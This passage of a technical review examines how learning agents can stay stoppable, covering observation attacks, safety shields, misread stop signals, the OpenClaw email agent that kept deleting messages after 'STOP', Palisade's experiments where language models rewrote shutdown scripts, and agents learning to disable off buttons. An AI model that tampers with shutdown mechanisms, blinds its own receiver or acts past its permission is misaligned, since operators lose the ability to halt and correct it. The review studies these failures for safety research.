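Randomness is also a disadvantage when a partner is trying to help. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, compared two players of a two-armed slot machine that secretly chooses which arm will pay. One player tosses a coin, and the other pulls each arm 500 times in a fixed order. According to the paper's formulas, the coin-tosser wins half the time whether the machine is friendly or hostile. The predictable player wins about 72 per cent of the time against a friendly machine, 28 per cent against a hostile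 one, and 13 per cent against a very hostile one.

People who work near a robot usually plan around what it normally does, and an operator who wants to stop it before it reaches a place where the signal fails has to predict where it will go next. Permanent randomness gives the robot a way out when its perception fails, but it makes the robot harder to predict even when its perception is working.

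## Robust policies and safety shields as other remedies

Permanent randomness frees a deceived agent by letting it do the right thing by accident. Designers could instead look for a policy that does reasonably well even when its observations are wrong, or add a separate check that blocks dangerous actions. Researchers have tested both ideas much more than permanent randomness, though they have paid little attention to interruptions.

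### An attacker with limited reach

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used model of this problem, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). It extends an ordinary MDP by giving each state s a set B(s) of states that an attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. At each step the attacker picks some ν(s) from B(s), and the agent takes action a with probability π(a | ν(s)). The environment responds to that action in the true state s. B(s) is usually a small neighbourhood of s, such as the positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error.

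Here the attacker chooses the worst observation for whatever policy the agent is following, whereas a POMDP's observation probabilities are fixed. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the worst attack on a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP in which the attacker's actions are the observations it shows the agent. An attacker who can practise against a copy of the agent can therefore learn this attack with standard reinforcement learning.

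Knowing B can make randomness unnecessary. In the three-state trap, if only z may look like y, the agent can take b whenever it sees y and alternate between y and x.

If x may also look like y, the agent can see y in both x and z, even though it needs to take a in x and b in z. Any fixed response to y then traps it either in x, at −1 a step, or in z, at −30 a step. If it instead takes a about 31 per cent of the time when it sees y, it can earn about 2.6 points a step under constant attack. Randomness helps here because the states that the attacker can confuse require different actions, but the agent needs far more of it than the 2 or 3 per cent considered earlier.

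### When a random policy is better

Zhang and colleagues prove that an SA-MDP can have a random policy that no deterministic memoryless policy matches in every state. Their example has three states in a ring, and the agent can stay or move to the next state. It gets a reward of 1 for moving from S1 and 1 for staying in S2 or S3. (The paper's list of transitions contains misprints, but the values it reports match this version.) The attacker can make any state look like any other, and γ is 0.99. The table gives each policy's value from each starting state.

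| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary best policy, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last three policies ignore the observation, so an attack does not affect them. Every other deterministic policy scores 0 under attack, because the attacker can always show it a state that triggers the wrong action.

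The example also shows that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state. To earn 100 from S2, the agent must stay there at every step, whatever it sees. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from S1, where a coin toss would earn 50.

This supports lasting randomness only up to a point. Suppose the agent follows the ordinary best policy but takes the other action with probability ψ. Its value is 100(1 − ψ) without an attack and 100ψ with one, so at ψ = 0.02 it loses 2 points in normal running and gains 2 under attack. An agent that ignores its sensors and moves on 2 per cent of the time has a value of about 52, 78 and 68 from the three states, which beats the coin toss in all of them. It is just as random as the first agent, but does better because the attacker has no influence on its choices. The small amount of randomness in Åslund and colleagues' design helps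 mainly where one lucky action brings the agent back within the operator's reach.

Memory can often replace randomness, as it could in the three-state trap. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher et al., 2026) introduces an algorithm that computes nearly optimal strategies when both the agent and the attacker have memory.

They tested it on the Atari game Freeway, over 12 decisions. At first the attacker had no effect, because the agent could learn one fixed sequence of moves that was optimal whatever appeared on the screen. They therefore started the game from one of two nearly identical screens, chosen at random, and let the attacker make either look like the other. The agent's value was 0.857 without an attacker, 0.759 when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered about 59 per cent of the loss.

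Memory can also help the attacker. In a small game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, the agent's value falls from 0.25 to 0 when both sides can remember, because the attacker adapts its lies to the agent's first move. They also prove that even with unlimited memory, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. This is a problem for infected MDPs because designers can't choose the state in which an agent's sensors fail.

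### Policies that react little to small changes

Zhang and colleagues' practical method is to train the agent to act almost the same way in neighbouring states. They measure the difference between two sets of action probabilities by the total variation distance, D, which is the largest gap in the probability they give to any group of actions. The most that the agent can lose to an attacker is then

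α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | s′)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward)

where the maximum covers every state s and every s′ in B(s). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802. Since no agent can lose more than 100 points in that case, the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.5 per cent. It justifies penalising large values of D during training, but it promises little about the resulting agent.

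Another method *smooths* the policy by adding random noise to the observation instead of the action. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses Gaussian noise to calculate guaranteed minimum scores. If an attacker shifts a reading by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, D between the noisy readings with and without the attack is only about 4 per cent, and it can be no larger between the resulting actions of any policy that acts on those readings. However, the agent has to work with noisier readings all the time.

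In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) split the agent into a network that estimates the state and a policy that acts on the estimate. For a given size of attack, they calculate which states the network might output and which actions the policy could then take. They simulate all those actions and look for the largest attack at which none of them leads to an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The method assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the designers know the true state during training.

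All these guarantees assume a limit on the size of the attack. A frozen camera may show something entirely different from the current scene, so its error can easily exceed that limit.

### Experiments on agents with safety limits

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked the observations of simulated robots that had learned to collect reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold. In the "run" tasks, a robot had to go fast without exceeding a speed limit or crossing a boundary. In the "circle" tasks, it could earn more reward by moving out of a safe zone.

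One of their attacks chose observations that would lead the robot to earn more reward. This works because a robot that earns more than the best safe policy must be breaking the safety limit; otherwise, that policy would not be the best. In the run task, the ordinary car earned 561 with almost no violations. Under this attack it earned 625, with a safety cost of 184. An operator who watched only the reward would have thought the car was doing unusually well and had no reason to interrupt it.

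Liu and colleagues then trained new robots while attacking them. The table compares ordinary robots with robots trained against the reward-raising attack, with results averaged over five training runs of each kind.

| Task | Reward without attack, ordinary | Reward without attack, robust | Safety cost under attack, ordinary | Safety cost under attack, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 | 498 | 184 | 0.04 |
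| Drone, run | 346 | 226 | 79 | 6.6 |
| Ant, run | 703 | 596 | 121 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 275 | 89 | 1.7 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 358 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Ant, circle | 187 | 123 | 81 | 3.0 |

The robust robots broke the limits far less, but earned 11 to 49 per cent less reward when nobody was attacking. They also faced attacks of the same size in testing as in training, so the results don't show what a larger error would do. Zhang and colleagues' penalty was less reliable here. It cut the car's safety cost in the run task from 184 to 12 but left the ant's at 123.

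*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) later found almost the opposite. Its attacker had no access to the agent's network, but used recordings of the agent behaving safely and practised in a similar environment. In tests on four simulated robot tasks and a driving map, Zhang and colleagues' kind of penalty reduced the safety cost of the attack, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. The attack method also ran on a physical mobile robot. Neither defence seems dependable against an attack it was not designed for.

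*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that the true state and the altered observation usually have the same best action, so the ordinary optimal policy is already fairly robust. This may well be true of most small errors, but a trap can arise from a single pair of states whose best actions differ.

An agent facing natural noise can also track its own uncertainty. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) tested a policy that receives a running estimate and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. The noise level was hidden and changed between episodes. The extra information helped most in the hardest cases and made the agent slightly more robust when the noise was worse in testing than in training. An attacker is harder to handle because it can make false readings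 look consistent.

### Shields and the sensors they rely on

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that are too risky. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, write σ(s, a) for the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps if the agent takes a in s and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows an action only if σ(s, a) is at most λ. If perception is perfect, the agent starts out safe and the shield always leaves it at least one action, they prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n′ steps is at most

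1 − (1 − λ)^n′

Over 30 steps, this is about 3 per cent for λ = 0.001 but 96 per cent for λ = 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only if λ is very small.

A shield that relies on the agent's sensors looks up the wrong state whenever the agent does. It may then allow a dangerous action or block the only safe one. In the sunken bay that looks like the loading dock, the shield would stop the robot from driving forward, even if the robot chose to do so at random. Such a shield can therefore remove the way out that permanent randomness is meant to provide.

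Researchers now study such failures. In a simulation of a humanoid robot, *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) adds noise to the distances between robot and obstacles, or delays them by up to ten steps, just before the safety filter uses them. *GUARDIAN* (2026) reports that attacks on a perception network can make a controller break its safety limits unless the controller has a filter designed for such attacks.

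### A guarantee from a set of possible states

Scarbro and colleagues' solution is to have the perception network output several possible states instead of one, using a method called conformal prediction. In their case study, a small simulated robot stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway, and the network sorts camera images into 15 states. With an error probability α of 5 per cent, the standard method works like this:

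1. Set aside images whose true states are known and on which the network did not train. Scarbro and colleagues used 15 per cent of their 5,500 images, or 825.
2. Score each image by how implausible the network finds its true state.
3. Sort the scores and use the 785th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new image, keep every state whose score is no higher than the cutoff.
5. Allow an action only if the original shield would allow it in all of those states.

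If the new image comes from the same conditions as the 825 others, the score of its true state is equally likely to have any of the 826 possible ranks. The probability that the score is within the cutoff is therefore at least 785/826, or just over 95 per cent. So at any single step, the shield has at most a 5 per cent chance of letting through an action it should have blocked. Over 30 steps, even the strictest setting in the study, α = 0.005, would allow up to a 15 per cent chance of at least one such error.

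The same conditions rarely hold in practice. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images with the robot placed at random, but a robot under control visits some positions much more often than others. They therefore leave the guarantee for the running system to future work.

The 5 per cent is also an average over all states. If z makes up 1 per cent of the images and the network gets it wrong every time, the method can still meet its target, but an agent trapped in z faces an error rate of 100 per cent. Interruptions cause a milder form of this problem because they change which states the agent visits, so a shield calibrated without interruptions may be less reliable once people use the stop button.

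In the experiments, crashes were generally less likely with the conformal shield than with a shield that assumed perfect perception. A stricter α gave larger sets of states, so there was more often no action that was acceptable in every state in the set. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that the agent could then halt, take another reading or alert a human operator. For an interruptible agent, the lack of an acceptable action would be a sensible trigger for an automatic interruption, though alerting an operator doesn't help if the stop signal can't reach the agent.

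### A guarantee from error rates in each state

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid the problem with averages by estimating error rates separately for each state, since these rates don't depend on how often the agent visits the state. For their shield, they assume that designers know exactly how actions change the state and have a limited number of labelled images from which to estimate how perception fails.

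Suppose a robot's camera reports whether there is a person in its path, and it makes no mistakes on 300 test images with a person and 300 without. A standard calculation then puts each error rate below 1.2 per cent with 97.5 per cent confidence, so both are below it with at least 95 per cent confidence. Before looking, the robot puts the chance of a person at 10 per cent. If the camera reports a clear path, that chance falls to at most

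(0.1 × 0.012) / (0.1 × 0.012 + 0.9 × 0.988) ≈ 0.13 per cent

If the designers require an action to be acceptable with at least 99 per cent probability, the shield lets the robot drive. There is at most a 5 per cent chance that the test images misled the designers, and this applies once to the whole deployment. If the images did not mislead them, each action the shield permits has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

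The full method applies this calculation to every combination of error rates within the intervals and carries the results forward from step to step, so it also uses what the agent's past actions imply about its position. Scarbro and Mangal found that it improved safety over existing shields in four simulated tasks. The version with the full guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version based on sampling lacks it.

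Now suppose dirt on the lens makes the camera miss half the people. After a report of a clear path, the chance that someone is in the way is about 5 per cent, but the shield still calculates 0.13 per cent and lets the robot drive. An infected MDP has this kind of change, because the error rates after t₀ differ from those the designers measured.

A shield can work without error rates. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes how to track every state the agent could be in, using only a list of which observations can occur in which states. The method still works with a dirty lens if the designers have listed "clear path" as a possible observation when somebody is there. But the shield then has to treat a one-in-a-million error like a common one, and Scarbro and Mangal warn that such shields can be too cautious to be useful.

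### Training an agent with overrides

Designers can also use overrides to teach the agent, so that it can eventually manage without them. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, do this with an algorithm called SAILR. It needs a backup policy μ that is safe from the starting position. For each action the agent proposes, it calculates

A(s, a) = Q_risk(s, a) − Q_risk(s, μ)

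where Q_risk estimates the risk of an accident if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy afterwards, with later accidents counting for less. If the proposed action is riskier than the backup policy's own choice by more than a set margin, the backup policy takes over. The learning algorithm records the override as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1.

Wagener and colleagues prove that the finished agent, running without overrides, is about as safe as the backup policy. Compared with the best policy, it loses at most

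2P/(1 − γ) + ε

where P is the probability that the best policy would ever have triggered an override, and ε is the error left over from learning. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and P = 1 per cent, the first term is 2 points out of a possible 100.

SAILR deliberately teaches the agent to avoid overrides by penalizing each one, which is what safe interruptibility is meant to prevent. This makes sense if an override always means that the agent was about to do something dangerous. But if faulty sensors trigger overrides in harmless places, the agent learns to avoid those places and keeps avoiding them after the designers have removed the override system and repaired the sensors.

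A Q-learner that records the shield's substitute action and receives no penalty for the override would not learn to avoid overrides. But if the shield always blocks an action, the agent never corrects its estimate of that action's value, just as if θ were 1. Letting dangerous actions through occasionally would defeat the shield's purpose, so designers have to exclude blocked actions from the maximum in the update or set their values another way.

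### Comparison with permanent randomness

| Remedy | Knowledge of the corruption | Cost in performance | States where nobody can stop the agent | Safe interruptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent randomness | None | 0.39 of 8.05 points a step in the three-state example | Offers a way out if a random action leads out | Proof for correct perception, no test |
| Robust training | A limit on the size of errors | 11 to 49 per cent of reward in Liu and colleagues' tasks | Covers them only if training penalises them | No test |
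| Shields for imperfect perception | Error rates, matching calibration data or a list of possible observations | The agent may be left with no permitted action | Can keep the agent away from those on a list | No test |
| Advantage-based intervention | Assumes a reliable estimate of risk | Up to 2P/(1 − γ) + ε | Can keep the agent away from those on a list | Trains the agent to avoid overrides |

If designers know where the stop signal fails, a shield looks like the better choice. They can declare those places unsafe, and the shield will usually keep the agent out as long as its model of the sensors is accurate. Designers who also want the agent to keep taking random actions permanently, as a precaution against unforeseen traps, would have to exempt some of those actions from the shield. When the agent can't tell where it is, they can't know which actions are safe to exempt.

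Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent with any of these defences remains safely interruptible, and there is reason to doubt that it would by default. Liu and colleagues and Wagener and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, an on-policy method, and in the off-switch gridworld only the on-policy agent, A2C, learned to press the button. Zhang and colleagues also applied their penalty to deep Q-networks, which are a more promising starting point because the penalty compares the agent's behaviour in neighbouring states and does not involve θ. But if an attacker alters observations during training, the resulting aliasing can let interruptions bias even a Q-learner.

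## When the stop signal itself is misread

An agent needs a sensor to detect that people want it to stop, and that sensor can fail like any other. For example, staff might stop a warehouse robot by radio. If someone presses the button while the robot is behind a steel door, the message might never reach it. Noise might also garble the message so that the software doesn't recognise it. Or the robot might mistake some other transmission for a stop signal and stop when nobody pressed the button.

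A lost message and an unrecognised one look the same to the person at the button, but they need different remedies. If the steel door blocks the message, the robot has to react to silence, as with the "all clear" signal described earlier, because better recognition software can't help. Less strict software helps with garbled messages but causes more false stops.

The interruption probability θ in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme measures none of this, because it applies only once the agent has the signal. Suppose a fraction q of all signals arrive and the software recognises a fraction d of those. Pressing the button then interrupts the agent with probability

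q · d · θ

which approaches qd as θ rises to 1. If q and d are both 99 per cent, about 2 per cent of stops fail however obedient the agent becomes. Early in learning, though, deliberate disobedience is the bigger problem. With θ = 1 − 1/√n, the agent ignores more than 2 per cent of the stops it recognises until its 2,500th visit to a state.

Pressing the stop button again helps when each attempt has a separate chance of working. Under the scheme, the agent independently obeys with probability θ at each step, so at θ = 0.9, holding the button down for three steps fails only once in a thousand attempts. Pressing again also helps against brief radio noise, but not if the receiver is broken or the software does not recognize the signal, because every press will fail.

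Q-learning's guarantee holds for every initiation function, so missed and false stops don't teach the agent to avoid or seek interruptions, as long as its states and its log of actions are correct. These errors still determine how often the agent stops when it should.

### How sure the agent should be before it stops

Suppose the robot has picked up something that may be a stop signal. Let p be the probability, given everything it has received, that somebody really wants it to stop. Let C_false be the cost of a needless stop and C_missed the cost of carrying on through a real one, each compared with making the right choice. The expected costs are then

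- (1 − p) · C_false if the robot stops
- p · C_missed if it carries on

Stopping is cheaper when p · C_missed is greater than (1 − p) · C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If missing a real stop signal is as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should stop when the probability of a real signal is above 50 per cent. If a missed stop is 99 times as bad as a needless one, the robot should stop when that probability is above 1 per cent.

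How likely a signal is to be real depends on how rare real stops are. Suppose people want the robot to stop in 1 of every 10,000 steps, and its detector catches 99 per cent of these stops and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of all other steps. Over a million steps, this gives approximately:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wants a stop | 99 | 1 |
| Nobody wants a stop | 1,000 | 998,900 |

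Only 99 of about 1,100 alarms (9 per cent) are real, even though the detector seems very accurate. The robot should still stop at every alarm if a missed stop does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless one. That ratio is plausible for a machine that can injure people, but less so for one that sorts boxes.

Catching every real stop would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9 to 9.1 per cent, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 50. The robot could also require two alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, 99 per cent of these double alarms are real, but the robot now misses 2 per cent of real stops instead of 1 and reacts a step later. If a stuck receiver causes the false alarms, the second alarm adds no information. It may be better to make false stops less disruptive, for instance by having the robot pause at the first alarm and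 shut down only at the second.

The costs in this rule have to be the operators' costs. The warehouse robot loses no reward when it misses a stop, since it carries in another box. Measured by that reward, C_missed is zero and the threshold is 1, so a robot that tuned its own threshold to maximise reward would learn to treat every signal as doubtful. Designers therefore have to set the threshold themselves and keep it out of the learning process.

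An attacker can make the error rates useless by forging stops or jamming real ones. Orseau and Armstrong mention a digitally signed message as one possible signal, because they want the agent to be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify. A signature makes forgery very difficult, but a genuine message with one damaged bit also fails the check unless the radio link can repair it. Signing therefore prevents some false stops but causes the agent to miss more real ones.

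### What false stops do to performance and exploration

In the example, false stops are ten times as common as real ones. If each stop lasts 60 steps, a robot that obeys every stop signal loses between 5 and 6 per cent of its time to false ones. Lowering θ would be a poor response, because the robot would be just as likely to ignore a real stop as a false one. Raising the recognition threshold would at least discard the most doubtful signals first.

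Scattered false stops do little harm to exploration, since the robot can still explore in the other 99.9 per cent of steps, but clustered ones can severely limit it. Suppose glare from a skylight makes an automatic detector report that the robot is at the edge of a drop every time the robot passes a certain spot. The robot has four actions and follows Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, ε = 1/√n and θ = 1 − 1/√n. Over 10,000 visits, it would make about 50 exploratory tries of each action without false stops, but only two or three with a false stop on every visit.

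The convergence proof still holds, but the number of tries grows only as the logarithm of the number of visits. In practice, the robot's estimates for that spot stay close to guesses, and the robot may never learn that the shortest route to the loading bay runs through it. If the glare triggers the detector on only half of the visits, the robot makes about 26 tries, so an intermittent fault does much less damage than a consistent one.

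### Whether an agent gains by blinding itself

An agent that loses reward to interruptions has a reason to block the signal. Whether it learns to do so depends on the learning rule. The warehouse robot earns 0.6 indoors and 1 on the half of its outdoor trips that rain doesn't cut short. Suppose it can cover its receiver before going out, which reduces its reward by 0.1.

A learner whose estimates include the shutdowns, such as ordinary Sarsa, values an ordinary trip at 0.5 and a trip with a covered receiver at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so covering the receiver is its best option. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa leave the shutdowns out of their estimates, so they already value an ordinary trip at 1, and covering the receiver would only lower that by 0.1. This again depends on an accurate log of actions. Without one, the Q-learner would also try to cover its receiver.

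Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily get the same protection. The evolution strategy that disabled its off switch in Langlois and Everitt's experiments is one such method.

Even with the right learning rule, the robot has no reason to look after its receiver. The Q-learner would switch the receiver off to save battery power worth 0.01 in reward. It would also take a slightly shorter route through a tunnel with no reception, and it would not spend a step wiping dirt off the antenna. Safe interruptibility removes only the motive that interruptions create, so any other motive, however small, can determine whether the robot keeps its receiver working. Designers can reward the robot for keeping the receiver working, or put the receiver where the robot can't affect it.

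Orseau and Armstrong encounter the same indifference when they consider scheduled interruptions, such as a one-hour shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. Operators would want the agent to expect the stop and prepare for it, perhaps by putting down what it is carrying. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted again won't do this, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

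### Hiding the interruption in a simulation

Riedl and Harrison proposed in *Enter the Matrix* that the agent should never find out that anyone has stopped it. Hiding the button is not enough, because the agent can learn from the button's effects without knowing it exists. If the agent locks a door during one trial, and that trial lasts longer and earns more reward, it will learn to lock doors.

They therefore give the button three functions:

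1. It replaces the data from the robot's sensors with data from a simulated copy of its surroundings.
2. It sends the robot's commands to a simulated body.
3. It halts the real body and lets a person steer it to safety by remote control.

The agent carries on with its task in the simulation and keeps earning reward. When the person lets go, the real robot may be far from its work and would lose reward on the way back. So the software makes a copy of the agent, which drives the real robot without learning while the original keeps learning in the simulation. When the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the software deletes the copy and reconnects the original to the real body.

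Riedl and Harrison tested this in a small gridworld with a Q-learning agent. The agent earned 10 points for each step in a goal cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes touched a button, which moved the agent away from the goal in a random direction. The agent could permanently disable the button by going to it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

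| Condition | Total reward in a trial | Does the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation with the gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation with an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The agent earns 11 points less for a step outside the goal cell than for a step inside it. The agent that disabled the button therefore gave up only two steps there to end the interruptions permanently. It did so despite using Q-learning, presumably because the experiment treated its removal from the goal as something that happened to it and not as a series of its own actions. Orseau and Armstrong's result suggests it would have left the button alone if its log had included the forced moves.

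In the simulation condition, the agent registered 9,967 points, but the real robot spent 263 steps away from the goal, so its actual work was worth only about 7,100 points. This gap is intentional, since the agent can't learn to avoid a loss that never reaches its reward signal, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much work gets done.

When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being outside the goal, the agent with the immediate return disabled the button every time, but the agent with the gradual return did not.

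The paper does not prove that the method works in general. A gridworld is very easy to simulate, but a real robot would need a simulation that matches its cameras, its depth sensors and the physics of its task. If the task were harder in the simulation, the agent could learn to avoid interruptions, and if it were easier, the agent could learn to cause them. The method also gives no guarantee once an agent can inspect and change its own code.

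More fundamentally, the method works by feeding the agent false observations, which other designers are trying to protect agents from. In Åslund and colleagues' terms, the operators create an infected MDP every time they press the button. An agent that learned to notice inconsistent readings, as a defence against attackers or broken cameras, might also notice the switch to the simulation. An attacker who took over the mechanism could use it to show the agent an entire false world.

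The false data also stays in the agent's estimates after the interruption ends. If staff stopped the robot because a ladder was in its path, and the simulation contains no ladder, the agent spends the interruption learning that the path is clear. Orseau and Armstrong's approach also has a drawback, since the agent has to disregard some real stops while it learns, but the agent at least learns from true data.

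### An email agent that kept going

Recent failures to stop have mostly involved agents built on large language models, whereas the theorems cover tabular learners. A language model has no table of Q-values and usually does not update its parameters while it works. It receives the stop signal as text, unless the surrounding software intercepts the text first. These cases therefore can't confirm or refute the theorems, but they show how a stop signal can fail in a system that people use.

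In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. According to her account, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a process that shortens the agent's record of the conversation when it gets too long. The shortened record no longer contained her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

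Her screenshots show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that, while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. She could not stop it from her phone. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that it stopped only when she killed its processes on the computer running it. The evidence comes from Yue herself, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the events as reported by her.

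Two separate failures seem to have occurred. Compaction erased a standing order not to act, much as the delivery robot with a short memory lost its record of crossing the forklift lane. Then the stop messages arrived but did not work. According to the project's release notes, a test version numbered for 24 February, the day after Yue's post, expanded the list of phrases that abort a task. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that", and made the software accept punctuation after a stop phrase. The notes don't mention Yue, but it is reasonable to infer that the earlier version had not recognised at least some of her messages as stops.

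All three of her messages are on the current list of stop phrases in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. A phrase must still be the whole message to match. By default, the software treats anything else a user sends during a task as guidance, which the model reads at its next step. Whether "stop, those are my tax records" stopped the task would therefore depend on the model's judgement. Users can change a setting so that any new message aborts the task. For some background processes, however, the documented method is to ask the agent itself to end the process, which is of limited use if the agent is malfunctioning.

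Strict matching prevents false stops, for instance when somebody asks the agent to find a bus stop. But for an agent that can delete emails, the threshold derived above justifies looser matching. If a needless stop loses one minute and a missed one loses a working day of 480 minutes, the agent should stop whenever there is more than a 1/481 chance (about 0.2 per cent) that the user wants it to. Almost any message containing the word "stop" would meet that standard. Sending several messages did not help Yue because the failure was systematic, whereas the draws in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme are independent.

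### Language models that interfered with a shutdown

In other cases, the model receives the signal and apparently understands it, but does not comply. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published the best-known experiments on this in September 2025, using several language models. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week BlueDot course project from that December, describes the design of the Palisade experiments and repeats part of it.

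In an isolated command-line environment, the model has to solve a short series of arithmetic problems, requesting each one with a command, and submit all the answers at the end. After a few problems, a message warns that the next request will shut the machine down. The model can make the request and leave the task unfinished, or it can interfere, for example by rewriting the shutdown script or changing its permissions. A run counts as resistance only if the model bypasses the shutdown.

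In one version, the model receives an instruction in advance to allow a shutdown even if it has not finished. OpenAI's o4-mini still bypassed the shutdown in 23.4 per cent of Palisade's 1,000 runs. In BlueDot's replication, it did so in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, a difference at the edge of what chance would produce with so small a sample. Palisade also found more resistance when this instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than in the user's message.

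Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained these results better than a drive for self-preservation. The model had been told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When the BlueDot project used prompts modelled on theirs, which clearly put the shutdown ahead of the task, o4-mini did not bypass it in any of 100 runs. This is strong evidence that the wording matters, although zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The project tested only o4-mini.

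In a follow-up, Palisade told models that they "MUST allow" the shutdown and that this took priority "over literally any other instruction". According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade concluded that clearer instructions reduced resistance but often did not eliminate it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance in xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Ambiguity can hardly explain why a model would tamper with the shutdown in nearly every run after such an instruction, but the tampering doesn't establish a wish to survive either. A model that has learned in training to finish tasks despite obstacles might treat the shutdown as another obstacle. Palisade said that neither survival behaviour nor ambiguity could be the whole explanation.

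A language model's compliance rate differs from θ because it results from training and wording, whereas designers set θ directly and a separate mechanism applies it whatever the agent has learned. Under the original wording, o4-mini's compliance rate was roughly 0.77 to 0.85. Nobody can simply raise that rate towards 1, and it may not hold for a different prompt.

Tampering is also worse than the disobedience that θ permits. An agent that ignores one stop in ten will probably obey the next one, but a model that has rewritten the shutdown script has also disabled later stops. The model could do this in these experiments because it had access to the script. Yue's last resort worked because she could end the agent's processes from outside, whether or not the model read her message correctly.

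## Whether an unsure agent is more willing to be switched off

A safely interruptible agent does not learn to resist interruptions, but it never judges whether a particular interruption would be good. An agent that does judge this seems to have a reason to resist with almost any goal, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that an agent that is unsure what a human wants has a reason to let her decide whether to switch it off. An agent with poor sensors might defer to her for the same reason, but this depends largely on whether it knows that its sensors are poor.

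### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot wants to do what is best for her, and it has three options:

- It can bypass the off switch and act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
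- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action unless U is negative, so a robot that waits gets the good outcomes without the bad ones. Compared with the better of its other two options, it gains

Δ = min{P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]}

The left-hand term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the right-hand term is the harm it would risk by acting alone. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

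The gain from waiting, Δ, shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more certain of U. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, Δ is about 0.083. Halving the standard deviation reduces Δ to about 0.004. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and it will wait only for a human who never makes a mistake.

The human's decision also has to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, a waiting robot would get U some of the time and 0 the rest, and it could do at least as well by choosing for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's choice as a message about her private preferences, and extends the analysis to humans with limited rationality.

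### When asking has a cost

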